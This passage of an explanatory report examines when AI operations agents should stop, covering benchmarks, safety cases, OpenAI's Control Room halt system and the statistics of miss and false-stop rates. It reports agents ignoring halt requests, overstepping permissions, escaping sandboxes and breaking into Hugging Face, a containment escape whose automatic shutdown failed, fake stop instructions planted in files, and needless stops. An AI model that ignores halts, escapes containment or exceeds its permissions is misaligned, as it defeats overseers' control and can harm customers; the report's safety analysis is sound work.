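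An agent that ignores a halt in a command's output may be following good security practice, because attackers can plant instructions in the text that agents read. That caution can't explain the 20 runs in which the halt arrived through the conversation. However, the samples are small, most of the models are old, and the remaining commands only read information, so carrying on did no damage. An agent might respond differently if it were halfway through deleting something.

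Munirathinam also tested a program outside the agent that ended the run as soon as a halt appeared in a tool result. It stopped all 120 runs across six models. On the same task without the program, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 20 of 20 runs, and the other five models stopped in a combined 8 of 100. As Munirathinam points out, the program succeeds by design, so the test mainly shows that the engineering works with different models. The program also requires a person or another program to decide that a halt is necessary.

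### Healthy systems and faults that agents can't diagnose

Operations teams get many reports of faults that turn out not to exist. A customer may complain about slow payments when the problem is her own internet connection. The right response is to conclude that the system is working and leave it alone.

*FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave three agents false complaints about healthy computer networks in 72 scenarios. The agents reported a fault in 24, 16 and 11 percent of the runs in which they gave an answer. They usually disproved the complaint but kept investigating until they found some harmless condition to blame. The agent with the most elaborate diagnostic skills had the highest error rate, apparently because it had more ways to find something. None of the agents had a rule for when to conclude that no fault exists.

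Many tests, including *SREGym*, can't detect this error because all their tasks contain a fault. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) is an exception, since some of its monitoring tasks present a healthy system. ImpasseBench also includes a version of the problem, in tasks where the bug was already gone. Agents should have reported this and left the code unchanged, but they did so in only 10.7 percent of runs. The escalation tool raised the figure only to 11.5 percent.

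In security operations, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 cases. The agent recognised 97.1 percent of real incidents but rejected only 73.4 percent of false alarms. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 alerts were real, it would confirm 97 of them along with about 2,630 false alarms, so about one in 28 confirmed incidents would be real. If it also disconnected the machine involved in each confirmed incident, most of the machines it disconnected would be healthy.

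#### When doing nothing would have been better

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, let agents change a running system. Each agent operated an online service with simulated customers for 90 minutes while about sixty faults arrived, often several at once. The researchers compared ten methods, one a fixed set of rules and the other nine each run with two different language models, for 19 combinations in total. They also ran the same faults without any intervention.

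In 7 of the 19 combinations, customers had more failed or slow requests than if nobody had done anything. Three were slightly to moderately worse, and each figure averages three runs, so small differences mean little. The other four were between 24 and 51 percent worse. All four used Kimi K2.5, and the same methods left customers better off than no action when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

No combination repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults while they were active. In one combination, 35 percent of the agent's interventions affected parts of the system unrelated to the incident it was working on. The fault schedule was much harsher than a normal hour in operations, and agents did better in shorter runs with fewer faults.

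The benchmark's main score gives credit for grouping alerts, locating faults and repairing them. An agent that did nothing would therefore score zero, even though its customers would have fared better than those of seven combinations. This problem is visible only because Tian and colleagues report the effect on customers separately.

#### Faults that the evidence can't settle

There seems to be no comparable test of whether language-model agents in operations escalate a fault when the evidence can't identify its cause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's simulated scenarios come close, since in some of them the agent can't confirm a system's state. There is also evidence of a habit that would make escalation less likely. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), agents sometimes overlooked a failed component's lack of logs, even though it was a clue.

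The best evidence from live operations comes from a system without a language model. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which identifies the causes of network incidents at Microsoft's Azure. Earlier systems there scored every suspect device and named the one with the highest score as the cause. Because some device always has a minor fault, they named a cause even when the network wasn't responsible, and 18 to 22 percent of their findings were false positives.

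CoreSec requires some sources of evidence to be present, treats some as decisive by themselves, and uses others only to support a verdict. It abstains if essential evidence is missing or the sources conflict. It has processed more than 700,000 incidents in three years. False positives fell below 1 percent, and its abstention rate fell from 10 percent at first to 1.5 percent in the most recent six months.

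So both errors fell, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the network and its monitoring may also have changed over those years. CoreSec also only diagnoses incidents. Its record shows that explicit abstention can work in operations for a long time, but it doesn't show that a language model would abstain as well.

### Should stopping come from training or from limits around the model?

*Knowing When to Stop* attributes agents' persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing faults in large infrastructure, argues that scoring can similarly encourage an agent to guess at a diagnosis. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, an agent with a 10 percent chance of being right should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the agent should guess only when its chance of being right is above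 75 percent. On this view, developers should change what they reward so that agents learn to stop.

The differences between models support this view. In ImpasseBench, all eight models had the same tools and instructions, yet the share of runs that hit the limit ranged from 0 to 90 percent. GPT-5.6's tendency to stop by itself must therefore come from the model. A model's own judgement could also cover situations for which nobody has written a rule, such as when two readings conflict but a monitor doesn't detect the conflict.

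But newer models aren't reliably better at stopping. Liu and colleagues found that the rate of correctly declining tasks rose by 13 points across the Claude models they tested and by 22 points across the Gemini models, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at doing tasks and worse at declining them. The Claude and Gemini gains are hard to interpret because the later models belonged to larger product tiers than the earlier ones. Neither ImpasseBench nor AgentAbstain trained a model to stop, so neither tested that proposal.

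The evidence for external limits comes from more direct experiments. The escalation tool, the monitor and the program that enforces a halt all changed what agents did without retraining. In *Agent System Operations* (2026), an external detector flagged all 72 faulty runs in a controlled test and interrupted none of the 24 clean ones, though 24 runs are too few to rule out occasional false stops.

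External limits catch only the problems somebody has anticipated, and the simplest, such as a fixed step limit, are crude. In ImpasseBench, agents had enough evidence of a lasting barrier after 7.5 steps on average. In a follow-up on other tasks, Qwen3-Coder 30B took about 38 steps on average when the fault was brief. A limit of 10 steps would therefore cut off most useful work, while the actual limit of 80 let a stuck agent waste about 70 steps. No fixed step limit avoids both problems, so a better stop rule has to respond to evidence.

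Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to compare the two approaches. Suppose an agent can't complete its task within its permissions and keeps making attempts. At each attempt, it tries something outside its permissions with probability $a$, and the environment lets this succeed with probability $b$. With probability $g$, it stops safely instead. If these probabilities stay constant and nothing else ends the run, the chance that the agent eventually oversteps is

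$$\frac{ab}{ab+g}$$

With $a$ = 2 percent, $b$ = 50 percent and $g$ = 4 percent, this is 1/(1+4), or 20 percent. Training that doubled the chance of a safe stop would lower the 20 percent to 11. Stricter permissions that halved $b$ would have the same effect, and both together would lower it to 6 percent. A budget of 20 attempts alone would lower the original 20 percent to about 13.

A real agent's probabilities won't be constant, since it may become more reckless or more cautious after each refusal. Still, the formula shows that each approach leaves some risk that the other can reduce. Bouke also reviewed 22 published incidents in which agents went beyond their permissions or tried to. In 13 the agent continued when it could have stopped, and in 20 the environment allowed the forbidden effect, so at least 11 incidents involved both.

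The experiments don't fit neatly into the two views either, because an escalation tool is external but works only if the agent chooses to use it. One model used it in only a fifth of the runs where it should have. For an agent with access to live systems, the evidence favours putting external limits in place first, because engineers can test them separately and they still work whichever model is running. Trained judgement then matters most for what the limits miss, such as a permitted repair based on a wrong diagnosis.

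### What the benchmarks leave out

Most safety evaluations of agents don't record a safe stop as a separate outcome. Bouke examined 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that only 26 did. In 79, a run that used up its budget counted as a failure, so an agent that recognised an impossible task could get the same result as one that never did. Only 20 recorded both safe stops and violations, and both are needed to tell whether an agent that stops more also does less harm.

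The faults are also artificial. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) notes that injecting faults gives researchers control but can't reproduce the natural mix of incidents. ImpasseBench applied ten of its twelve blockers to every task and the other two wherever they could work, regardless of how common each is in practice. A company whose agents mostly encounter brief faults would see far more false stops and far less benefit from the escalation tool.

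The tests also leave out most of the harm a mistake can do. In the experiment with the monitor, a script answered every escalation at once, so asking for help took the agent only a few steps. At the payment company, the same request wakes an engineer, and customers wait until she has logged in. Missed stops also do little harm in these tests, since nobody loses data when an agent wastes 67 calls in a simulated folder. SRE-Marathon comes closest to measuring real harm because it counts failed and slow requests, but its customers are simulated.

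The longest tests of language-model agents described here, the SRE-Marathon runs, lasted about an hour and a half. Over six months, engineers might begin to ignore an agent's tickets or approve its requests without reading them, and the agent's tools and permissions would change. Developers also keep releasing new models, so the version a company runs may stop quite differently from the one researchers tested.

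## How does stopping enter a safety case?

The rollback agent has a gate, budgets, a fallback and an engineer on call. Before letting the agent change live payments, the company still has to argue that these protections work together. It would make that argument in a safety case, whose top claim could be that using the agent adds no unacceptable risk to the payment service.

To judge what the agent adds, we have to compare operations with and without it. Suppose the company ships 30 faulty releases a year and engineers take 40 minutes to undo each one by hand, so customers have 20 hours of slow payments a year. The agent needs up to 10 minutes for diagnosis and 12.5 for the rollback. If it undoes 24 of the releases itself and passes the other six after 10 minutes to an engineer, who still needs 40 minutes for each, the total falls to 14 hours. But six fewer hours of slow payments may not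 make up for one night on which the agent causes 5,000 customers to pay twice.

Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. They warn that people may tolerate a risk less, or more, when it comes from an autonomous system, so a direct comparison with the older way of working may not show whether the system is safe enough. They also note that the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. In this example, managers would accept the risk, while customers and the on-call engineer would bear it.

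### The claims under the top claim

Eight claims about stopping support the top claim. A *defeater* is safety engineers' term for a finding that would undermine a claim, and it helps to name one for each claim before collecting evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the limits of safe operation | A hazard analysis, checked against past incidents, of when a rollback can do harm | A past rollback that did harm although it met all the gate's conditions |
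| The gate or the monitors detect when the agent reaches a limit | Trials with two releases at once, a database change or a silent log store | A database change that the release records don't mention |
| The agent stops in time | Timings of slow cases, from the first failed payment to the last command | A stop that finishes after the executor has begun on the next two machines |
| The safe state is reachable and safe | Stops forced at every point of the rollback, under full traffic | Both versions process the same payment, and the customer pays twice |
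| Someone can take over | Unannounced drills at night, timed until the engineer has the right diagnosis | The alerting tool depends on the service that has failed |
| False stops are rare enough that staff do not disable the rule | Records of needless stops, overrides and changed settings | An engineer has set the gate to approve every request |
| The stop does not share the agent's faults | Trials that give the agent false readings or misleading text | The agent and the executor rely on the same faulty monitoring tool |
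| All of this stays true after updates | A list of changes that require new trials, and the results for each version | A new language model goes live on the strength of the old trials |

The top claim depends on all eight. A fast stop doesn't help if it leaves the machines in a state where they charge people twice, and the machines won't reach a safe state if an engineer has switched off the rule that puts them there.

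Supporting one claim can also undermine another. Suppose engineers complain that rollbacks are slow, and somebody cuts the time for which the executor watches each pair of machines from two minutes to one. A stop that takes 96 seconds now comes too late to protect the next pair, so a change that makes staff happier with the rule has invalidated the claim that the agent stops in time. If nobody listed the watching time among the settings that require a new trial, the last claim fails too.

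Shared faults are hard to find by looking at one part at a time. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for arguing that advanced AI systems are safe, suggests that developers first ask what each subsystem could do wrong by itself, then what could go wrong when they interact. The rollback agent has no credentials, so it can't change a machine by itself, but the executor could if a bug made it start a rollback nobody had requested.

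A stop can fail when it relies on the same data as the agent. Suppose the agent and the executor both get their failure rates from one monitoring tool, and the tool starts to count good payments as failed. The agent asks to undo a healthy release. The executor is meant to stop if the restored machines fail more payments than the others, but the tool is equally wrong about all ten machines, so the restored ones look no worse and the executor finishes undoing the release. Separating the stop from the agent's reasoning protects against a confused model, but not against an error in their shared data. A second source, such as the bank's record of completed charges, would help.

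### Leaving the conditions a system was designed for

The eight claims don't cover every way the agent could do harm. Hawkins and colleagues, in their guidance on autonomous systems, divide the safety argument into two parts, one showing that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and the other that it stays safe outside it. Most of the claims about stopping belong to the second part. A rollback that meets all the gate's conditions could still be a mistake, for example if the release it undoes had closed a security hole. No stop rule would fire, because nobody had thought of this as a limit. A full safety case therefore needs a separate branch on hazards inside the context, with stopping as one of several ways to deal with them.

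The outside half rests on recognising the boundary, crossing it safely in either direction, and having a strategy for the other side.

#### Recognising the boundary

A system often can't measure its real limit and must use a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car can't measure rain intensity directly, so it uses the sensor that speeds up the windscreen wipers. This is acceptable because the wipers switch to rapid before the rain reaches the limit, so the car errs towards stopping.

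The payment company can check its gate the same way. The real limit is that the old version must be able to handle data written by the new one. As a stand-in, the gate checks that the release records show no change to the database layout. Suppose the new release keeps the same layout but stores amounts in cents instead of dollars. The records show no change, but the old version reads a $20 payment as $2,000. The stand-in is therefore wrong in the dangerous direction, because it can pass when the old version can't handle the data. The gate also requires a test of the old version with current data, but that catches the mistake only if the test includes payments stored by the new release.

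Developers then have to consider four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and coming back in. In each, the system can detect the boundary too early or too late, detect one that isn't there, miss one that is, or keep a result for too short or too long a time. Keeping a result too briefly causes rapid switching. If the payment service moves to delayed charging whenever more than 5 percent of payments fail, and the rate wavers between 4.8 and 5.3 percent, the service could switch back and forth every few seconds. Constant switching like this overloaded AWS's health checks in October 2025. The usual fix is to make it harder to switch back, for example by requiring the failure rate to stay below 2 percent for ten minutes first.

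Trials can only sample such a boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues also call for simulation and analysis where the boundary is complicated. They treat mathematical proof as a useful addition to testing, not a replacement for it. The executor is a simple example of why. With two of ten machines out at a time, eight are serving customers. If one was already broken, seven are left, which is just enough. If two were broken, six are left and the gate must refuse. A program can check every such combination, even in a larger system where no set of trials could guarantee full coverage, but it can't check whether seven machines will carry the traffic on the busiest shopping day of the year.

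#### Crossing it

The guidance studies transitions using a model with four states, in which the system is either inside or outside its context and either acting autonomously or not. Most transitions between these states should be safe, but the system should never start acting autonomously while outside its context, whether it was inside or outside the moment before. For example, the rollback agent should not activate and request a rollback while an engineer is repairing the database by hand.

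Checking the other transitions reveals a flaw in the design. The gate allows a rollback only if there was a single release in the past hour, but another team could ship a second release while the executor is halfway through the rollback. The agent would then be outside its limits, even though it was within them when it made the request, and some machines would be on the old version, some on the faulty one and perhaps some on the newest. The design holds new releases only as part of the safe state, after the agent has stopped. It should hold them from the time the agent requests the rollback.

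Handing over to a person is a common strategy when a system is outside its operating context, and Hawkins and colleagues list ways it can fail. Familiar ones include slow reactions and lost skill. They cite a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering, so a drill should run until the engineer has the service under control. Another is the unsafe override, in which a person misunderstands what the system is doing and takes over when it was behaving well. An engineer who logs in during a paused rollback will find machines on two different versions. If nobody has told her that this is the safe state, she may mistake it for the fault and push the new release back onto every machine.

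#### After deployment

The guidance covers only the assurance of single systems before they go into operation, so it offers little help with the claim about updates or with simultaneous stops like the ones at Facebook.

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, deals with the first of these at more length. It was first published in 2020, and Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case but sets no stopping distance or reaction time. It lists many topics that the case must address or give a reason for leaving out, including how the vehicle recognises that it has left its operational design domain (the conditions it may drive in) and what it does then.

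Its most useful idea for operations is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody was harmed. To test the claim that the agent stops in time, the company could record how long each stop takes and set the threshold at 120 seconds. A stop of 130 seconds that no customer noticed would otherwise look like a success, but with the indicator it would count as evidence against the safety case, and somebody would have to find out why it was slow.

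### How the duty to give evidence grows with authority

An agent that only reads logs doesn't need this much argument. Bilal and colleagues propose an assurance contract in which the amount of evidence required depends on what the agent may do. They define a level of authority by the tools the agent may use to look things up, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it can't bypass. The rollback agent may look up logs, measurements and release records, and its only tool for making changes is a request. Adding another tool for making changes would move the agent to a different level, even if the agent never used it.

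The levels below follow the survey's ladder, from retrieving information to closed-loop control. The last column applies the idea to stopping.

| Authority | What a payment agent may do | What the company has to show about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only help | Search logs and summarise them | It reports missing evidence, and a budget ends its searches |
| Recommendations | Suggest a cause and steps for an engineer to take | It declines to name a cause when the evidence doesn't settle one |
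| Proposed changes | Draft a change and run checks on it, but not apply it | A refused draft ends the run |
| Limited execution | Undo one release through the executor | It stops in time, in a safe state, and an engineer can take over |
| Closed-loop repair | Keep making changes and checking the results | All of the above over many repairs in a row, with a limit on their combined risk |

Separating proposals from execution matters most for stopping. If an agent fails to stop when it should, an engineer loses some time reading the draft when the agent can only propose changes, but the same misjudgement affects customers once drafts can take effect without her.

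A company could meet every term of its contract and still have an unsafe agent. For instance, the contract might require a successful trial of the rollback, and the team might hold that trial on a quiet Sunday. The safety case has to explain why the trial is evidence of how the rollback would work on a busy Friday.

Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence becomes weaker as agents are given more authority. It is comparatively strong for reading and for diagnosis that relies on tools, and much less complete for configuration changes, limited execution and closed-loop operation. The heaviest duties therefore fall where there is the least published work, and a company that wants an agent like this one will have to produce most of the evidence itself.

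#### What the incident and trust studies can contribute

Only a test of a language-model system on an operational task counts as direct evidence under the survey's definitions, so the incident and trust studies don't qualify. They still have two uses in the rollback agent's safety case.

The incident studies help to find hazards, and one of the gate's conditions already comes from an incident that Sillito and Kutomi describe. The company could go through all thirty of their incidents in the same way, checking whether the gate would have refused each harmful repair or the executor would have halted it. A repair that would have passed every check is a defeater for the first claim. An afternoon of this would probably be more useful than another week of trials on faults the team has already thought of.

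Trust studies test assumptions about people. The claim that someone can take over depends on the engineer answering the tenth call of the month as readily as the first. The experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in which false alarms made people respond less to later alarms, give good reason to doubt this. The experiments used students and a simulated system, so the company can't use them to predict how much slower its own engineers will become. But the results are enough to show that one drill in the agent's first week won't support the claim for a year.

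In both cases, an outside study can weaken a claim or give the team something to check, but it can't show that this executor halts in 96 seconds. The studies are a reason to include a branch on stopping in the safety case, and they support the survey's claim only in that sense. The company has to supply the evidence for that branch from its own trials.

### Can a safety case become an exercise in confirmation?

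On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct, that this danger had existed for decades, and that a careful safety case would have identified it. The people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years, and treated the work largely as documentation.

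In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, Nancy Leveson wrote that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to give less weight to other evidence. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

This could happen with the rollback agent. To support the claim that it stops in time, the team times 200 stops on a test system, and all of them finish within two minutes, which looks convincing. Someone trying to disprove the claim would ask what could make a stop slow. Of the 96 seconds, 30 are for payments in progress to finish, and that time depends on the bank. If the bank is slow and the payments take 90 seconds, the stop takes 60 + 1 + 5 + 90 = 156 seconds, and the executor has already moved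 on. Another 200 stops on the test system would not have shown this, because the bank's replies are simulated there.

Defenders of safety cases have mostly answered by making the search for counter-evidence part of the method. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* asks developers to record possible defeaters in the case and explain why they think each has been dealt with. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, confidence in a claim grows as developers rule out reasons to doubt it. If they have ruled out no serious doubts, the claim earns little confidence, however much evidence supports it.

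This changes what the team writes down, but the same people are writing, with the same motives. A team that hopes to launch the agent next month can list ten weak defeaters and rebut them all. Independent review addresses the motive more directly, though it can fail too. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and the *Nimrod Review* found that QinetiQ had signed off work it had not properly checked. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones, written by people who know the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

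A reviewer of the rollback agent would add little by only reading the safety case, but would have a real chance of finding the slow bank if allowed to choose the fault, the night and the on-call engineer for a test, and to stop the launch.

### Do AI developers' safety cases include stopping?

In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) described the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as nascent. Six months later, OpenAI began to put such cases into practice. Stopping plays a large part in these cases, although they concern the training and testing of new models, which is very different from the work of a repair agent in a payment company.

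OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that structured safety documentation should exist before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and its training rewards the better attempts. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to models that staff or customers already use.

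Under the guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in the time allowed, according to Bu Shuqing in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If a new problem turns up that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs should take effect at once. This second rule ties stopping to the safety case itself, since an activity has to end when the argument that justified it no longer holds. Few of the older methods are so explicit about this.

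The guidelines also address the worry about confirmation. Another team member looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. All of them work for the company, although internal overseers and auditors are also meant to have access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would prefer vetoes at more levels, including the board and technical staff. Mowshowitz thinks following the full list would be a great improvement, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

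By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The statement also mentions the 35-second halt, which is carried out through a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how this system is connected to safety cases. Every research job that runs AI agents must have an approved safety case and is given an identity number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the job is no longer allowed to continue. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores Control Room's recent answers to cope with the number of requests.

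Of the claims made for the rollback agent, this design best supports the one about shared faults. OpenAI put the stop in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code varies and changes often, so a mistake in one experiment can't disable it. The stop is also designed to keep working when researchers update their code.

Other claims are less secure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's ordinary program may keep running after it loses access to the model. A stopped job is therefore not necessarily in a safe state. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request, which prevents missed stops but causes a false stop for every research job at once. A research company can tolerate that, but a payment company that copied the design could take all its repair agents out of service when it most needs them.

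#### What the evidence shows so far

OpenAI tested its new monitors on the records of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence for the claim that a monitor detects the limit, at least for a kind of escape its designers already knew about, but it is no evidence that anyone would have stopped the agents in those 30 hours.

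An incident on 20 September tested that part. A model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, up to 168 minutes after the escape.

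By design, it should have taken much less time. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and the halt itself takes 35 seconds, so the slowest stop would take just over an hour.

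A safety case that reported only the first 18 minutes of the September incident would describe a success without stating anything false. The incident also shows a weakness in the later guideline about unacknowledged alerts. Someone quickly acknowledged this alert, so a rule that pauses the run only when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have paused it. The August rule is better here because it depends on whether anyone has shown the alert to be false.

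Control Room became public seven weeks after this failure and is meant to prevent a repeat. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or system has decided to stop the job. CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no figures for how often the system has ended jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts, and no independent results for its performance under different conditions.

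## How much testing does a claim about stopping need?

A company that claims its agent stops when it should has to know how often the agent fails to stop. Nuclear engineers face the same question about the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Such a system sits idle most of the time, so engineers judge it by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when it is needed. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the target for the protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

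We can treat an agent's stop in the same way. A demand is any occasion on which the agent should stop, and the expected number of harms in a year is

$$H = D \times m \times c$$

where $D$ is the number of demands in a year, $m$ is the miss rate (the share of demands on which the agent carries on), and $c$ is the chance that a missed stop does harm.

The figures in this example are invented. A company's repair agent does 10,000 jobs a year and needs to stop in 200 of them. One in ten missed stops does serious harm, and the company will accept at most one such harm every five years, or 0.2 a year. The miss rate can then be at most 0.2/(200 × 0.1), or 1 percent.

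The company could also reduce the harm without improving the agent's judgement, either by keeping unsuitable jobs away from the agent, which lowers $D$, or by making more of its actions reversible, which lowers $c$. Aviation shows how much $c$ matters. The figure Perez cites for unstable approaches amounts to a miss rate of 97 percent, but most of these approaches still end in a safe landing.

### How many trials the claim needs

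Suppose the agent's true miss rate is exactly 1 percent. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a miss is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5 percent when $n$ is 299. So if the company runs 299 representative trials and the agent stops in all of them, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 percent. To allow for one miss, it needs enough trials that

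$$0.99^n + n \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

which first holds when $n$ is 473. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, sets out this method for any test that ends in success or failure. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of this kind, according to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022).

By the same arithmetic, the payment team's 200 timed stops, all fast enough, support a claim that at most about 1.5 percent of stops are too slow. Even that claim holds only if the test system behaves like the live one.

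An agent that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss in 473 trials raises its chance of passing to 32 percent. An agent with a miss rate of 0.1 percent would pass the longer test 92 percent of the time, so a company that wants its agent to pass at the first attempt needs one with a miss rate well below the permitted one.

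The team also has to choose the test before it starts. If it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees a single miss, an agent with a miss rate of 1 percent passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If engineers change the agent after a miss, the earlier trials no longer measure its miss rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that for reactor protection systems, engineers usually fix the fault and then resume testing with a new sequence of demands.

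### The cost of false stops

Trials in which the agent should stop don't show how often it stops without cause. With a miss rate of 1 percent, the agent in the example makes 198 of the 200 necessary stops. If it also stops on 2 percent of the 9,800 jobs that don't need it, it makes 196 false stops, and about half of all its stops are false. At 5 percent, it makes 490 false stops, which is 71 percent of the total. If each false stop takes an engineer half an hour, the time spent on them rises from 98 hours a year to 245, and engineers may also become slower to respond to necessary stops.

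The company can measure the false-stop rate more easily because ordinary jobs are plentiful. If the agent stops needlessly on 20 of 1,000 of them, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is between about 1.2 and 3.1 percent. But it has to measure both error rates on the same version of the agent with the same settings, or it could combine the low miss rate of a version that stops often with the low false-stop rate of one that rarely stops.

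*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single error rate can be. The researchers insert a request to shut down into a recorded session of an agent's work and observe whether the model stops. In one experiment, models could not check where a request came from. On a set of command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B carried on after 47.5 percent of genuine requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 4 percent. The researchers then hid fake requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests and Qwen for none. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether a test uses genuine or fake requests.

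When the models had a tool for checking a request's signature, the rate at which they carried on after genuine stop requests fell to 11.7 percent for Qwen and 1.1 percent for Gemini. Qwen had no failures in 32 trials with fake requests, but that supports only an upper bound of about 9 percent on its failure rate.

### Why two layers don't simply multiply

The company could add a monitor that stops the agent when it carries on too long. Suppose that, of all the times the agent should stop, the agent misses 1 percent and the monitor misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1 percent × 10 percent, or 0.1 percent, of those times.

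But some faults affect both. Suppose a fifth of the agent's misses happen because a shared data source is wrong, which also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses all of that fifth and 10 percent of the rest, so the joint miss rate is

$$1\% \times (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 0.28\%$$

In the example, expected harm rises from 0.02 to 0.056 a year. The company is still within its limit, but multiplying the two rates in the safety case would understate the harm by almost two-thirds.

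Real agents can depend on each other more strongly than this. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two agents work in relay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with the second agent continuing from the files the first had left. Both agents broke the sandbox's rules in four times as many relays as their separate rates would predict if their violations were independent, probably because they faced the same task and files.

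Testing the agent and the monitor separately can't show how often they miss the same demands. If the agent misses 1 percent of all demands and the monitor misses 10 percent, both could miss the same demand anywhere from zero to 1 percent of the time. Running both in the same 299 trials doesn't measure this well either, because an agent with a 1 percent miss rate would produce only about three misses for the monitor to catch. To support a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent directly, the company would need 2,995 trials without a joint failure, according to the documentation of the Python library reliability. It could learn more from fewer trials by running the monitor on cases the agent is known to miss, but the result would depend on how well those cases represent the misses that happen in practice.

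### When the trials don't resemble the work

The figure of 299 assumes that the trials are independent and match the demands the agent will meet. *ShutdownMod* reports 63,000 tests, but these come from 50 tasks or recorded sessions in each of three collections. It tested each model 60 times on each task, using six different requests at each of ten points in the work. A model that behaves badly on one task may do so in many of its 60 tests, so Biyani and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks.

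If a model passed all 3,000 tests in one collection and the tests were independent, the results would support a miss rate of at most 0.1 percent. If the tests on each task always had the same result, they would amount to only 50 trials, and the bound would rise to 5.8 percent. The correct bound lies between these two figures.

Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* considers a cautious assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. A very long run of successes can eventually lower this assessor's confidence, because the tests begin to look like repeats of one another. This doesn't happen if there is a real chance that the system has no faults at all, which may be true of a simple reactor protection system but is hard to believe of a language model.

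The choice of tasks matters too. With the signature check available, Qwen carried on after 0.9 percent of requests on bug-fixing tasks and 11.7 percent on command-line tasks. In the invented company, those rates would mean 0.18 and 2.3 harms a year. A team that tested only bug-fixing would therefore approve an agent that did more than ten times the permitted harm in command-line work. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of tasks also used different interfaces and scoring rules.

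#### Rare and severe cases

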